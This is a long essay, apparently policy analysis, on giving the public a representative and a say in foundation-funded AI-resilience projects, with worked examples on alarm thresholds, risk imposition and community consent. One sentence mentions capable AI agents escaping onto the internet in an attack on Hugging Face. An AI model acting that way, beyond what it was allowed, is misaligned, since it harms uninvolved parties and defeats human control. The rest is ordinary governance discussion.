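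For most projects, it is probably best to let the representative publish dissents and briefly delay decisions. Both powers refer a dispute to a body that voters can remove, whereas a veto lets the representative settle it. Referring disputes to that body also partly answers Himmelreich's worry that more participation can reduce other voters' say.

### Writing values into a project charter

A representative who can delay a decision needs a standard to judge it by. Otherwise, people in a dispute can appeal only to their own tastes. A project charter, the written rules that bind a project, can supply that standard. It covers the project's purpose and limits, what the project must disclose, and how it makes decisions.

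The best available guide to writing such a proposal is research on how technology makes policy. *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) uses the term "governance-by-design" for the deliberate use of technology to embed values or policies. DNA screening software is an example, because it applies a policy about who may do which research, but the biologist sees only a rejected order. Mulligan and Bamberger warn that governments and companies can hide their aims this way, sometimes without meaning to, and that the public loses sight of a policy once it becomes a technical detail.

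They would still use technology to serve public values, but under conditions. Three of their principles concern regulation. Regulators should put human and public rights first. They should have broad authority and enough technical expertise to use it. Policymaking should stay public, with the values in a design stated openly and affected people involved throughout. A fourth principle is that the technology itself should stay flexible where possible, so that it does not lock in one set of values.

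Mulligan and Bamberger wrote these principles for government and illustrate them with initiatives of the Biden administration, in which Mulligan served. They do not claim that the principles would work inside a private grant, but each has a fairly natural counterpart there. Rights become limits that the director may not trade away. The representative's independent expert supplies some of the missing competence. The project publishes its reasons, and engineers build the alarm so that staff can adjust it later without replacing the sensors.

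The first step in writing the charter is to list the choices people could disagree on even if they agreed on the facts. Staff will miss some, because a value judgment in a technical project usually looks like a number in a settings file. It helps to ask who would be worse off if each number were raised, and who would be worse off if it were lowered. Ordinary risk assessment does not identify these choices. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that it can leave open which values are at risk, especially when the harms are disputed and hard to measure.

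The representative then finds out what the public thinks about the items on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* suggests a sensible division of work: the public defines the values, and experts concentrate on the issues that matter most to the public. One Project would divide the work similarly in its global assembly. Residents can say how many needless alarms they would accept to learn of an outbreak two days sooner, without having to set the exact alarm threshold themselves.

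A panel of residents drawn by lot could do this over two weekends for a large project. Smaller projects may need a cheaper method, which AI might provide. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 746 people helped set a budget for AI safety in three ways.

Participants in the experiment discussed the budget directly with AI agents, had an AI agent represent them in a debate among agents, and gave their views to an AI that reasoned alone. If agents can represent people accurately, a public representative could consult hundreds of residents about a small grant at little cost.

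Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* warns that AI systems that summarise public opinion are not neutral. It cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. A representative who uses AI to summarise public comments should read a sample of the originals and ask some of the people who wrote them whether the summary is fair.

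Even an accurate count of opinions can miss a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group because, as Cohen and Suzor note, the majority may not recognise it. If a false alarm usually means that officials knock on doors in one immigrant neighbourhood, a citywide poll will barely reflect the effect on its residents. The charter should record who bears the burden of each choice as well as what most people prefer.

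Next, the representative and the staff turn these views into clauses that the project could fail. A promise to respect privacy is too vague to break. A promise to destroy every sample within 30 days is something an inspector can check. Each clause also needs a decision attached to it, so that someone has to consult it at a particular moment. For an invented virus-testing network, some of the entries might look like this:

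| Choice that rests on values | Clause that someone can test | Decision it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Which districts get testing first | At least half of the first 100 sites serve districts with below-average incomes | Approval of the site map |
| What else the laboratory may look for | No tests for drugs or human DNA, and no sample kept beyond 30 days | Signing of the laboratory contract |
| Who learns of an alarm | The city's health officer learns within two hours, and the foundation no earlier | First live test |
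| How the project ends | The council gets a year's notice and free use of the software | Any decision to close or sell |

No charter can cover every situation, so the director should be able to depart from most clauses by giving written reasons beforehand, or within 72 hours afterward in an emergency. The director could not depart from the limits that protect rights, such as the ban on testing for drugs. The council could also use the written reasons to see when an exception has become normal practice.

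The last step is regular review. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to respond to what a government is already doing and to revoke their consent. It argues that users of AI systems should likewise be able to raise problems together after release. Residents who agreed to sewage testing in principle may change their minds after a year of false alarms. The project should give them a simple way to complain, pass the complaints to the representative and bring the charter back to the council every year.

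### An alarm threshold for 200 sites

Zaremba wants the OpenAI Foundation to help detect new outbreaks sooner. In a detection network, much can depend on one setting. Suppose a foundation pays for 200 sites that each test sewage daily for unfamiliar pathogens. The figures in this example are invented.

Each test produces a score, and a score above a threshold sets off an alarm. Harmless genetic material sometimes scores highly, so some alarms are false. The network runs 200 × 365 = 73,000 tests a year, so a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 73 false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to bring the rate down to 0.01 per cent would cut that to about seven, but the tests would be more likely to miss a faint trace of a real pathogen.

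At the more sensitive setting, residents near any one site would see a false alarm about once in three years, which they might hardly notice, but the central laboratory would have to deal with one every five days. At the stricter setting, the laboratory would have one about every 50 days.

The strict setting gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect an outbreak. Suppose that early in an outbreak, a daily test at an affected site has a 50 per cent chance of catching the pathogen at the sensitive setting and 20 per cent at the strict one. If those chances stay constant and each day's result is independent, detection takes two days on average at the sensitive setting and five at the strict one. If infections double every three days, the outbreak will roughly double in size during the extra three days. In a real outbreak the chance of detection would rise as the pathogen spread, so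 the gap might be smaller.

Over ten years, the sensitive setting would produce about 657 more false alarms than the strict one. If one real outbreak occurred in that time, the sensitive setting would give the city three more days' warning. Whether that is worth the extra false alarms depends on how the city responds to each alarm. If it runs a second laboratory test at $500, the extra alarms would cost about $330,000 over the decade, which most people would think cheap. If it closes the nearest school for a day, the city would lose about 657 school days, and many parents would object.

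Without a representative, the grantee's engineers would choose the threshold, perhaps after a call with the foundation's programme officer. They might well choose carefully, but their laboratory is small and the foundation fears headlines about a false epidemic. Both are reasons to prefer the strict setting, but they have little to do with how residents weigh early warning against disturbance. The engineers would enter 0.01 per cent in a settings file, and nobody outside the project would know they had made a choice.

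Before the engineers fixed the design, a representative would ask them to explain the options in plain language, including the false alarms and delays expected from each. She would take the options to the city's health officer and a panel of residents. Suppose the residents don't mind how often the laboratory double-checks a sample but want very few false public warnings. The engineers could then keep the sensitive setting and add a second, different test. If that test wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, about seven of the first test's 73 false alarms a year would be confirmed, as few as under the strict setting.

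This improvement has drawbacks. The second test takes time, it will sometimes miss a real pathogen, and a contaminated sample could give a wrong result on both tests. But the strict setting suited the staff, and the engineers might never have looked for an alternative if no one had asked. The engineers would still do the calculations. The residents would say which harms they most wanted to avoid, and the director would adopt the final rule and answer to the council for it.

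The rule has to allow for luck if it is to be testable. In a quarter of about 18,250 tests, a rate of 0.1 per cent gives 18 false alarms on average, so a limit of exactly 18 would be broken nearly half the time by a network that worked perfectly. Chance alone would produce 28 or more in only about one quarter in fifty, if the alarms are independent, so 28 is a better point at which to investigate. The clause might read:

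> The network must use a first-stage setting designed to give false alarms, meaning alarms that later testing does not confirm, in 0.1 per cent of daily tests. The laboratory must report a first-stage alarm only to the city's health officer and the public representative, and must run a second test within 24 hours. The project must not issue a public warning on an unconfirmed alarm unless the health officer orders it. The director must review the setting within 30 days if the network records 28 or more false alarms in a quarter, or if doctors find an outbreak that the network missed. Before changing the setting, the director must give the public representative 14 days' notice, written reasons, and estimates of the effect on false alarms and time to detection. The representative may publish a dissent and may once delay the change by up to 30 days for the council to consider it. The director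 may change the setting immediately in an emergency that the health officer has declared, but must publish reasons within 72 hours. The project must submit this clause to the council for review every year.

### Why not put the public in charge

Supporters of public control will object that the foundation still picks the cause, even with a public representative in each project. McIntire would tax AI fortunes and use the revenue for large grants over ten years to a few established institutions in fields such as pandemic response. That would take the choice of cause away from donors.

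Public funding does not give the public a say in every decision either. If the World Health Organization ran the network with tax revenue, its engineers would still have to choose an alarm threshold, and residents would be no more likely to know about it. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, Cominassi and Bani treat public funding of AI as only a beginning, because who controls a system and who decides its purpose remain political choices. A representative and a charter could be just as useful in a government-funded project.

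The proposal's main advantage over public control is that a single foundation could adopt it next month. Taxes like Sanders's need a majority in a legislature, and One Project's global assembly needs the cooperation of many governments. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed its development, but this support has not produced a law. For the next few years, holding out for public control would realistically often mean that the same projects go ahead without a representative.

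Appointing a representative also takes little time. Even for a project as urgent as the international institution that Harris and Deb propose, a public body could appoint one while the director was still recruiting staff. And if a government later lost interest in pandemics, a testing project could carry on with some public oversight.

A hundred projects with a hundred charters would also produce the variety that Rob Reich values in foundations. Some cities would prefer sensitive alarms and others strict ones, and a legislature could compare the results before writing a national standard. A legislature that started with one national rule would get consistency sooner but learn less about the alternatives.

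The proposal answers some of the philosophers' objections better than others. A representative with the power to delay would provide much of the public input and oversight that Lechterman asks of donors. To meet his demand that donors stay only temporarily, the charter needs a date by which a public body will decide whether to take over. Saunders-Hastings would probably remain uneasy, because a city that depends on the foundation's money is still not its equal, even with a public representative in the project.

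### How it could go wrong

A foundation makes its biggest decision, how to divide its budget, before any project exists. Representatives in fifty pandemic projects could improve each one, but they would have no say in whether some of the money should have gone to people who lose their jobs to AI. The board would still decide that. A foundation that took the proposal seriously would also have to give the public a say in that division, perhaps through a citizens' assembly.

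A slower danger is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees, even without a bribe. A representative who spends three years among friendly, overworked virologists will come to see the project as they do. By the second year she may think of 73 alarms as a burden on the laboratory and forget that residents asked for them. Regular meetings with residents would help, as would a single fixed term, though she would then have to leave soon after learning enough to ask good questions. Some representatives will instead use the seat to run for office.

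A foundation might also want the representative mainly for show. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* describes "participation-washing", in which organisations invite critics in, turn their objections into harmless reports and keep full control of the outcome. The Programmable Mutter blog post *There's a model for democratizing AI* says OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in public input offered "a thin patina of legitimacy". Mulligan and Bamberger warn that private governance can produce ceremonial structures that make a company look legitimate but do little for public values.

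A ceremonial representative could be worse than none, because a council may stop asking questions once it has one. Outsiders can check whether the role is ceremonial by comparing draft decisions with final ones. If the representative has objected 20 times in two years and the project has changed nothing, either the objections were poor or the project ignored them, and the written reasons should help to show which. A long period without any objections may also be a sign that the role is ceremonial.

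If a representative's powers exist only in a foundation's policy document, no outside body can make the foundation respect them. Austin raises the same problem about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate safety testing. The companies say they modelled it on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin argues that the brokers' organisation works because a government regulator oversees it, and that no regulator oversees the AI companies' version. The representative's charter should therefore be a contract between the foundation, the grantee and the council, so that the council can go to court if the director ignores a delay.

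Even with a good contract, the proposal depends heavily on one representative. Residents disagree with one another, and the best evidence on whether anyone can speak for them all is the record of lay members and public directors elsewhere. Embedded evaluators at AI companies avoid this difficulty because they only have to report on safety.

No contract can make a foundation renew a grant. If the representative's dissents annoy the board, it can let the project end, which also ends the representative's seat. The foundation could set aside a final year's costs at the start, in the same account as the representative's salary. The council would then have 12 months to find other funding or decide that the city can do without the network.

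## Which projects need the public's consent

A foundation that sought public agreement for every grant would make very few grants, and many grants impose no decisions on anyone outside the project. Critics of private donors say that choices about preparing for AI determine which risks the public bears, while defenders reply that gifts don't coerce anyone. Each side is right about some projects, and philosophers who write about risk and voting offer a way to tell which.

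### When one person may put another at risk

Risk imposition means exposing people to a possible harm they have not agreed to bear. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) starts from a right that others not endanger one's health or property. The right is prima facie, meaning it holds unless something outweighs it. If nothing could outweigh it, nobody could drive a car through a town. Requiring each person's consent would not work either, because you could veto your neighbour's car and she could veto your coal fire, leaving what Hansson calls "a society of stalemates".

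Risk analysts usually accept a project if its total benefits are larger than its total risks. Hansson tests this approach on a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and ten if the gas is released, so this approach favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

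Hansson's preliminary rule is that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A rule that allowed a risk only when the person exposed gained more from it than she lost would ban most driving, since she gains nothing from a stranger's journey. Hansson's rule can allow driving because people can trade risks. She puts up with other drivers and they put up with her. Similarly, she might live near a factory whose products she never buys, while its customers live near the factory that supplies her. He requires the system to be equitable because one that benefits everyone a little might still leave one class with all the dangerous jobs.

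Under this rule, a foundation that pays for research on a dangerous virus would have to show the laboratory's neighbours that they themselves were getting a fair deal, perhaps through safety measures, compensation or early access to a vaccine. It could not justify the research to them just by citing the millions of people the vaccine might save.

The neighbours may also reasonably rate the danger higher than the laboratory does. Hansson points out that for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong can be the largest part of the risk. Suppose engineers estimate the yearly chance of a leak at one in a million, but there is one chance in 1,000 that they have made a serious mistake and the real figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake.

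Hansson's rule leaves open who should judge whether a system is equitable. If the foundation judges this itself, the neighbours' right depends on the opinion of the organisation that wants to override it.

### If nearly everyone is affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. The principle is harder to apply when someone has to decide who can vote.

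The political philosopher Robert Goodin explained the difficulty in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes, so nobody can identify the affected people before the vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give practically everyone in the world a say in practically everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts this as the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle. It concludes that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of setting the boundaries of a democratic community.

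The objection is serious for AI resilience, because a pandemic could reach anyone. If a grant for better masks affects everybody who might catch a virus, and everyone affected must consent, a foundation would need the whole world's permission to make the grant.

Some philosophers would give people different amounts of influence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss weighting each person's vote on a decision in proportion to how much it affects her. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, to divide among decisions as they like. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* instead bases inclusion on people's essential interests in developing themselves and governing their own lives. On that view, a family living next to a virus laboratory has a claim to a say, but a taxpayer doesn't have one just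 because he would have preferred a different mask.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons applies the principle to AI in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, but concedes that the set of affected people is hard to define and may change quickly. He would also limit the number of decision-making bodies, because democratic decisions take a lot of resources. These are good reasons to use a rough threshold for grants instead of attempting exact voting weights. A rough threshold is enough to distinguish the laboratory's neighbours from the mask critic.

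The people running the project should not set that threshold alone. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* gives the example of nineteenth-century Britain, where middle-class people who had won the vote became reluctant to extend it to others because each new voter would dilute their power. A foundation's board has the same reason to conclude that its work affects few people. A city's health officer, or another official with no stake in the grant, would be a better judge.

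### Four questions about a project

Hansson's rule and a narrower all-affected principle suggest four questions:

- Does the project create a new risk?
- Does it shift risk from one group to another?
- Does it bind people who cannot opt out?
- Would it be hard to reverse?

The right that Hansson starts from applies when a project creates a risk, and his requirement of fairness applies when it shifts one. Asking whether people can opt out narrows the all-affected principle to those who cannot avoid a project and so need someone to refuse it for them. Nobody needs to vote on behalf of people who can easily avoid it, because they can refuse it for themselves.

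When to seek the public's consent depends mostly on whether a project can be undone. If a city could shut a project down in a week and be no worse off, its organizers could reasonably run a small trial and seek consent before expanding. They need consent before starting any project that would leave a lasting change, because a later refusal could not undo it.

A project needs public consent when it creates or shifts a serious risk, or imposes rules that matter to people's lives, and the people affected have no practical way out. Consent here means agreement by a body that answers to those people and can stop the project by refusing. It would be a mistake to decide by counting risks, because one large risk to people who cannot escape it matters more than three trivial ones.

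"Serious" is hard to define precisely. Hansson quotes Robert Nozick's remark that a tradition which treats stealing a pin as a violation of rights has no obvious place to draw a line between large and small risks. The theory gives no numerical threshold, which is another reason for someone outside the project to classify it.

### Research, repairs, screening and detection

Four typical projects of the kinds that Zaremba wants the OpenAI Foundation to support show how much the answers can differ.

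| Project | New or shifted risk | Can people opt out? | Hard to reverse? | Whose agreement is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for alignment research | Usually neither | Yes | No | The researchers' |
| Free security repairs for hospitals | A faulty repair, and some added danger for hospitals that repair late | Hospitals can, patients mostly cannot | Usually not | Each hospital's |
| Screening standard for DNA orders | Burden moves to researchers with harmless orders | Not once most suppliers adopt it | Increasingly | A legislature's or regulator's |
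| Pathogen-detection network | False alarms and loss of privacy | No | Equipment no, released data yes | The city council's |

An alignment grant normally doesn't need the public's consent, because it produces papers, software and training methods that other people can ignore. A company might use the results to release a more powerful model sooner, which could put the public at risk, but the company makes that decision and needs to justify it. Consent is needed if the research itself involves running capable AI agents that could get out onto the internet, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to be part of a test.

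Repairing hospital software carries a more ordinary danger, which is that a faulty repair could take down the appointment system. In OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits, at most about one in six merged changes broke something. But a hospital can test a repair on a spare machine first and restore the old version if it fails. Patients cannot realistically opt out, but they also benefit when an attacker fails to shut the hospital down. The hospital already makes decisions about its equipment for them, so a city vote on each repair would add nothing.

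But the hospital's agreement does not cover other hospitals. A published repair can show attackers where the flaw was, so hospitals that install it late may be in more danger than before. The foundation can reduce this danger by warning all hospitals that use the software and giving them time to install the repair before publishing the details.

The screening standard is the hardest of the four because it protects the public only if nearly every supplier follows it, which makes it coercive for researchers, who then cannot avoid it. If some suppliers do not check orders, someone who wants dangerous DNA will look for one of them. A trial with willing suppliers needs no public consent, but a universal standard does, and researchers should be able to appeal against a blocked order. The public has to consent before the standard spreads, because it becomes harder to reverse every year as suppliers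 build their ordering systems around it.

A detection network is much easier to reverse, because workers could remove the sensors within days. But nobody could recall data already released, and residents cannot opt out of having their sewage sampled or of the network's alarm threshold, so the city council should approve the network before sampling starts. It does not need to hold a referendum, because the risks are small and fall on the same people the network protects.

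### When waiting is also dangerous

All four questions concern what might go wrong if a project goes ahead, and leave out the people who might die if it doesn't. Hansson's right covers risks from other people's actions, so a foundation that never builds a detection network has not violated it, even if residents are harmed by a disease that the network would have detected.

A donor should also ask who remains in danger while the project waits, and whether anyone else can protect them. The answers should affect how quickly a public body decides. A council could vote within two weeks during an outbreak, or approve a network for six months and then review it. Serious danger is a better reason to speed up the decision than to skip consent, especially if the project would put new people at risk. The neighbours of a virus laboratory still have a claim to be asked when a disease is killing people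 elsewhere, though the severity of the disease could make it unreasonable for them to refuse fair terms.

Delaying a project to consult residents can also save lives if it makes the project last longer. Suppose a detection network would prevent ten deaths a year and a proper consultation would take six months. Waiting would lead to about five deaths that the network could have prevented. If residents would force the network to close after three years unless they were consulted, and consultation would keep it open for ten, the delay would save far more lives than it lost. If they would have welcomed the network anyway, the delay would gain only their agreement. Donors can't know in advance which is true, but earlier projects offer some evidence.

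### Cambridge votes on recombinant DNA

In spring 1976, a Harvard committee decided that the university could safely do recombinant DNA research in its biology laboratories, as The Harvard Crimson's *Town-Gown Relations* recounts. Scientists had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they disagreed about whether the results might be dangerous. Harvard planned a special facility in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for the work.

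The city council held two crowded hearings, on 23 June and 7 July. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that at the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more hazardous experiments and created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to examine them. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

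James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter how he chose the board's members (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had considered combining supporters, opponents and neutral residents, but expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists had started the dispute and few people who understood the subject had an open mind. He chose residents instead, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun on a hospital's board, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. The city's health commissioner was to chair the board. It could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval, request the universities' safety reports and see their laboratory designs.

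Cambridge Day reports that board members met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would. In December they unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the federal safety guidelines with extra conditions. The board could only advise, so the decision went back to the council. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban, which failed. On 7 February 1977 the council passed the conditions into law by nine votes to none, including Vellucci's vote in favour.

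The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most hazardous class of experiments. Laboratories had to train their staff, test their organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and report unusual illnesses among their workers. Each institution's safety committee had to include at least one community representative who had no ties to the institution and whom the city's Health Policy Board was to approve. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

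Harvard had made its own decision before the city intervened, but the council acted before the disputed experiments went ahead. Consent came from elected politicians advised by a lay board, and their refusal to allow the most dangerous experiments was legally binding. The process took seven months from the first vote, which is a tolerable delay for a new field of research.

Cambridge also included only people within its city limits, though a dangerous organism could have spread beyond them. People in neighbouring towns had an interest in the result but no vote. Still, one city's rules protected them better than none, and the residents nearest the laboratories had the strongest claim to be included.

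### Harvard's balloon and the Saami Council

Harvard was also home to the donor-funded Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. Professors David Keith and Frank Keutsch wanted to release a small plume of particles high in the atmosphere and measure how it behaved. The results might help others judge solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space.

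Harvard set up an external advisory committee in 2019. *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, an article by some of its members, says the committee's task was to develop a way of governing the research. The researchers planned a test flight from Kiruna in northern Sweden, where the Saami, an Indigenous people, live. The Saami Council, which represents them, objected to the flight and to research that might lead to technology for manipulating the atmosphere. The council wrote that there were "no acceptable reasons" to carry out the project in Sweden or anywhere else, according to a news report on TechYes.

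The same report says the committee recommended cancelling the flight after it received the letter. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight in 2021, according to a campaign group's account, Geoengineering Monitor's *The HOME! Alliance celebrates the defeat of a high-profile solar geoengineering experiment* (2024). According to Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, the researchers told the committee in August 2023 that they had suspended the work, and Keutsch announced in March 2024 that he was no longer pursuing it. The project never ran a field test, which Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

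Harvard had sought advice from a committee it appointed, which had no authority to consent for anyone in Sweden. The Saami Council objected when the team already had a site in mind. Its refusal counted in the end, but nobody had agreed beforehand whose refusal would count or what changes the researchers could offer in response.

The four questions do not fully capture the dispute, because the Saami Council was worried about where the research would lead. A single small plume might create little risk and disappear quickly, but even a harmless experiment can make a dangerous decision more likely, and everyone on Earth would have to live with a technology that altered the climate. A donor who asks people to consent only to the first step should be able to tell them who will decide on the next one. Otherwise, opposing the experiment may be their best chance to influence the final decision.

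The refusal may also have harmed people. Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports the scientists' argument that not doing the research could be riskier than doing it. The climate scientist Ken Caldeira warned that the world might one day need solar geoengineering urgently. If he is right, people in hot countries could suffer because of a decision they had no part in. They might still have opposed SCoPEx. Geoengineering Monitor says that countries of the Global South blocked an attempt to legitimise solar geoengineering at a United Nations meeting a few weeks before Harvard's announcement.

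In Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024), a committee member warns that such public disputes, in Sweden and later in Alameda, California, could also make researchers less open, and adds that one researcher had already said so. If only publicly announced projects risk refusal, donors have a reason to keep quiet. A rule that applied to every outdoor experiment, publicised or not, would remove that reason.

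### Engineered mice on two islands

On Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, off Massachusetts, ticks pick up Lyme disease from white-footed mice and pass it to people. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, proposed releasing mice with edited genes that would make them and their descendants immune. The altered population could last for decades, and residents could not opt out of living among the mice. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the decision as one for "civic governance rather than informed consent".

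The researchers presented the idea to about 30 people at a Nantucket Board of Health meeting in June 2016. The next month they spoke to health officials from the six towns of Martha's Vineyard and to 100 residents and visitors at a library there. They offered a choice of designs before they began their experiments. In a show of hands, most people favoured making the mice resistant to both Lyme disease and ticks, if possible. Later conversations suggested that a smaller majority preferred to use only DNA from the same species of mouse.

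That preference ruled out a gene drive, which spreads a trait through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. The researchers had already refused to build the self-spreading kind because it would probably reach the mainland. They had also planned to try the mice first on small, mostly uninhabited islands, where they believed they could undo a release by trapping the engineered animals and bringing back wild ones. Because of these choices, the project needed less consent. Goodin's problem becomes manageable when a project's effects stay mostly within a place whose residents already vote together.

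The Boards of Health appointed a steering committee for each of the two islands, and each committee included an outspoken sceptic, according to *Driving towards ecotechnologies*. Malcolm MacNab, then chairman of Nantucket's board, did not want the board to make the final decision. In MIT Media Lab's *Voters to decide on intro of altered mice to combat Lyme*, he says the project will fail unless the island accepts it. The plan was to put the project to Town Meeting, where Nantucket's voters decide local matters directly. Releasing the mice would also need approval from local, state and federal regulators.

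Asking early does not seem to have slowed the project much. The researchers expected to need years to develop the mice whatever the residents thought, and the public meetings took place during that work. Residents also raised possible ecological effects that the scientists had not thought of. But the evidence that the islands support the plan comes mainly from the researchers themselves, and a show of hands among people who chose to attend is a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. Graziadei reports in *Plan For Genetically Engineered Mice To Fight Lyme Disease On Nantucket* that only about two dozen people came to an update on the island more than six years after the first proposal. Nantucket had nearly 200 confirmed cases of Lyme disease the year before that meeting. One attendee, the ecologist Allison Snow, still had many questions.

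Even here, some of the people affected have no vote. The islands' population grows about tenfold in summer, and visitors can catch Lyme disease too, but they can't vote in local decisions unless they settle there. Giving permanent residents the final say seems reasonable, because they would live with the altered mice all year, while visitors can take part in the meetings or spend their holidays elsewhere.

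Residents have not yet had the chance to refuse a release. In June 2026, Fox News' *Popular summer destination ravaged by Lyme disease bets on radical new solution* reported that researchers were still exploring the plan. MacNab told Graziadei that the plan would "likely" have to go to some kind of community vote if the trials succeeded. That is a weaker guarantee than Cambridge's ordinance, which let the city close a laboratory. The researchers could strengthen the guarantee by signing an agreement with the island now, while neither side knows how the vote would go.

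## Whether one representative can speak for the public and change a decision

A public representative in a virus-testing project has to speak for a whole city, whereas voters at a town meeting can each speak for themselves. The director she speaks to understands the technology better than she does and can usually go ahead without her. She could fail because nobody can represent so many people, or because she represents them well and the director ignores her.

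### What it takes to represent someone

Theorists of representation still start from four kinds of representation that Hanna Pitkin distinguished in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, formal representation depends on who gave the representative her position (authorisation) and who can punish her or demand an explanation (accountability). A representative can also resemble the people she represents, or act for them by advancing their interests. She can also be a symbol, as a monarch is, if people accept her as standing for them.

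Each kind of representation has its own test. If the council voted properly to appoint the representative, it authorised her, but she may still do the job badly. A nurse who lives near the sewage sensors may resemble her neighbours but misjudge what they want, and a retired epidemiologist from across the city might serve them better without resembling them. Pitkin called representation paradoxical because a representative can face contradictory demands. If residents want fewer alarms and the representative is sure that more would save lives, she has to choose between what they prefer and what she thinks is good for them.

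A single appointee can pass the formal tests if the council chooses her openly and can dismiss her. She cannot resemble a whole city, though a panel of 50 residents drawn by lot might come close. But Pitkin doubted that resemblance gives anyone the right to decide, and the political scientist Henry Farrell applies her argument to AI in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. Like a map, a panel that mirrors the population gives information about the whole, but this kind of representation "entails neither authorization nor accountability". Farrell adds that such a panel has probably broken up before the public learns its conclusions, so people who dislike them have nobody to complain to.

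A panel can therefore report what residents think, and the representative, who holds her position for three years and whose name residents know, can act on that information and hear complaints.

Holding her to account will be hard because councillors will not see most of what she does, and some of it will be secret. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks people rely too much on the threat of punishment, which often does not work. She would focus more on choosing someone who already wants what the public wants. The representative should then explain her reasons and answer questions, with dismissal as a last resort. For the testing project, this would mean appointing her carefully and then holding regular public meetings where residents could ask why she had accepted a particular alarm rule.

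Another theorist, Andrew Rehfeld, holds that a person becomes a representative when the relevant audience accepts her as one. This helps explain how a token representative can be useful to a foundation. Its board might treat her as speaking for the public even if most residents have never heard of her.

### When residents disagree

Mansbridge's advice to choose someone who wants what the public wants assumes that the public wants something in particular. Suppose residents fall into three equal groups, each with its own view of the virus-testing network:

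| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about outbreaks | Sensitive alarms | Strict alarms | No testing |
| Worried about disruption | Strict alarms | No testing | Sensitive alarms |
| Worried about privacy | No testing | Sensitive alarms | Strict alarms |

The third group dislikes testing, but if the city insists on it, they want alarms sensitive enough to catch outbreaks early. Two-thirds of residents then prefer sensitive alarms to strict ones, two-thirds prefer strict alarms to no testing, and two-thirds prefer no testing to sensitive alarms. Whichever option the representative supports, two-thirds of the city would prefer a particular alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

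Opinion seldom divides so neatly, but the example shows that even a survey of every resident might not give her a majority position to defend. In that case she should tell the council how residents are split and let it choose, because councillors can bargain with one another. She can also look for an unlisted option, such as adding a second laboratory test.

Disagreement within a minority is easier to overlook. In *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, the psychiatrist Robert Klitzman (2012) points out that belonging to a group does not mean a person can or wants to speak for it. One university official told him that her research ethics board had relied on a man for his knowledge of American Indian communities, but found that he knew little about doing research there.

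Some disputes are too deep for any appointee to settle. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how Americans argued over the formula that helps decide who receives a donated kidney. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first but had to include patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. The groups took a decade to reach a compromise most of them could accept. A city cannot take a decade to set an alarm threshold, and it probably does not need to. But if a project raises a question as divisive as who gets a kidney, a foundation should not expect one person in a project meeting to replace that kind of debate.

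### One vote in nine

A representative who knows what residents want still has to get the project to act on it. Giving her a vote might help. Suppose she has one of nine votes on the committee that makes the project's decisions. Her vote changes the result only when the other eight members split four to four. If each of them votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of votes. Exactly four members vote yes in 70 of these, so her vote would decide the result about 27 per cent of the time.

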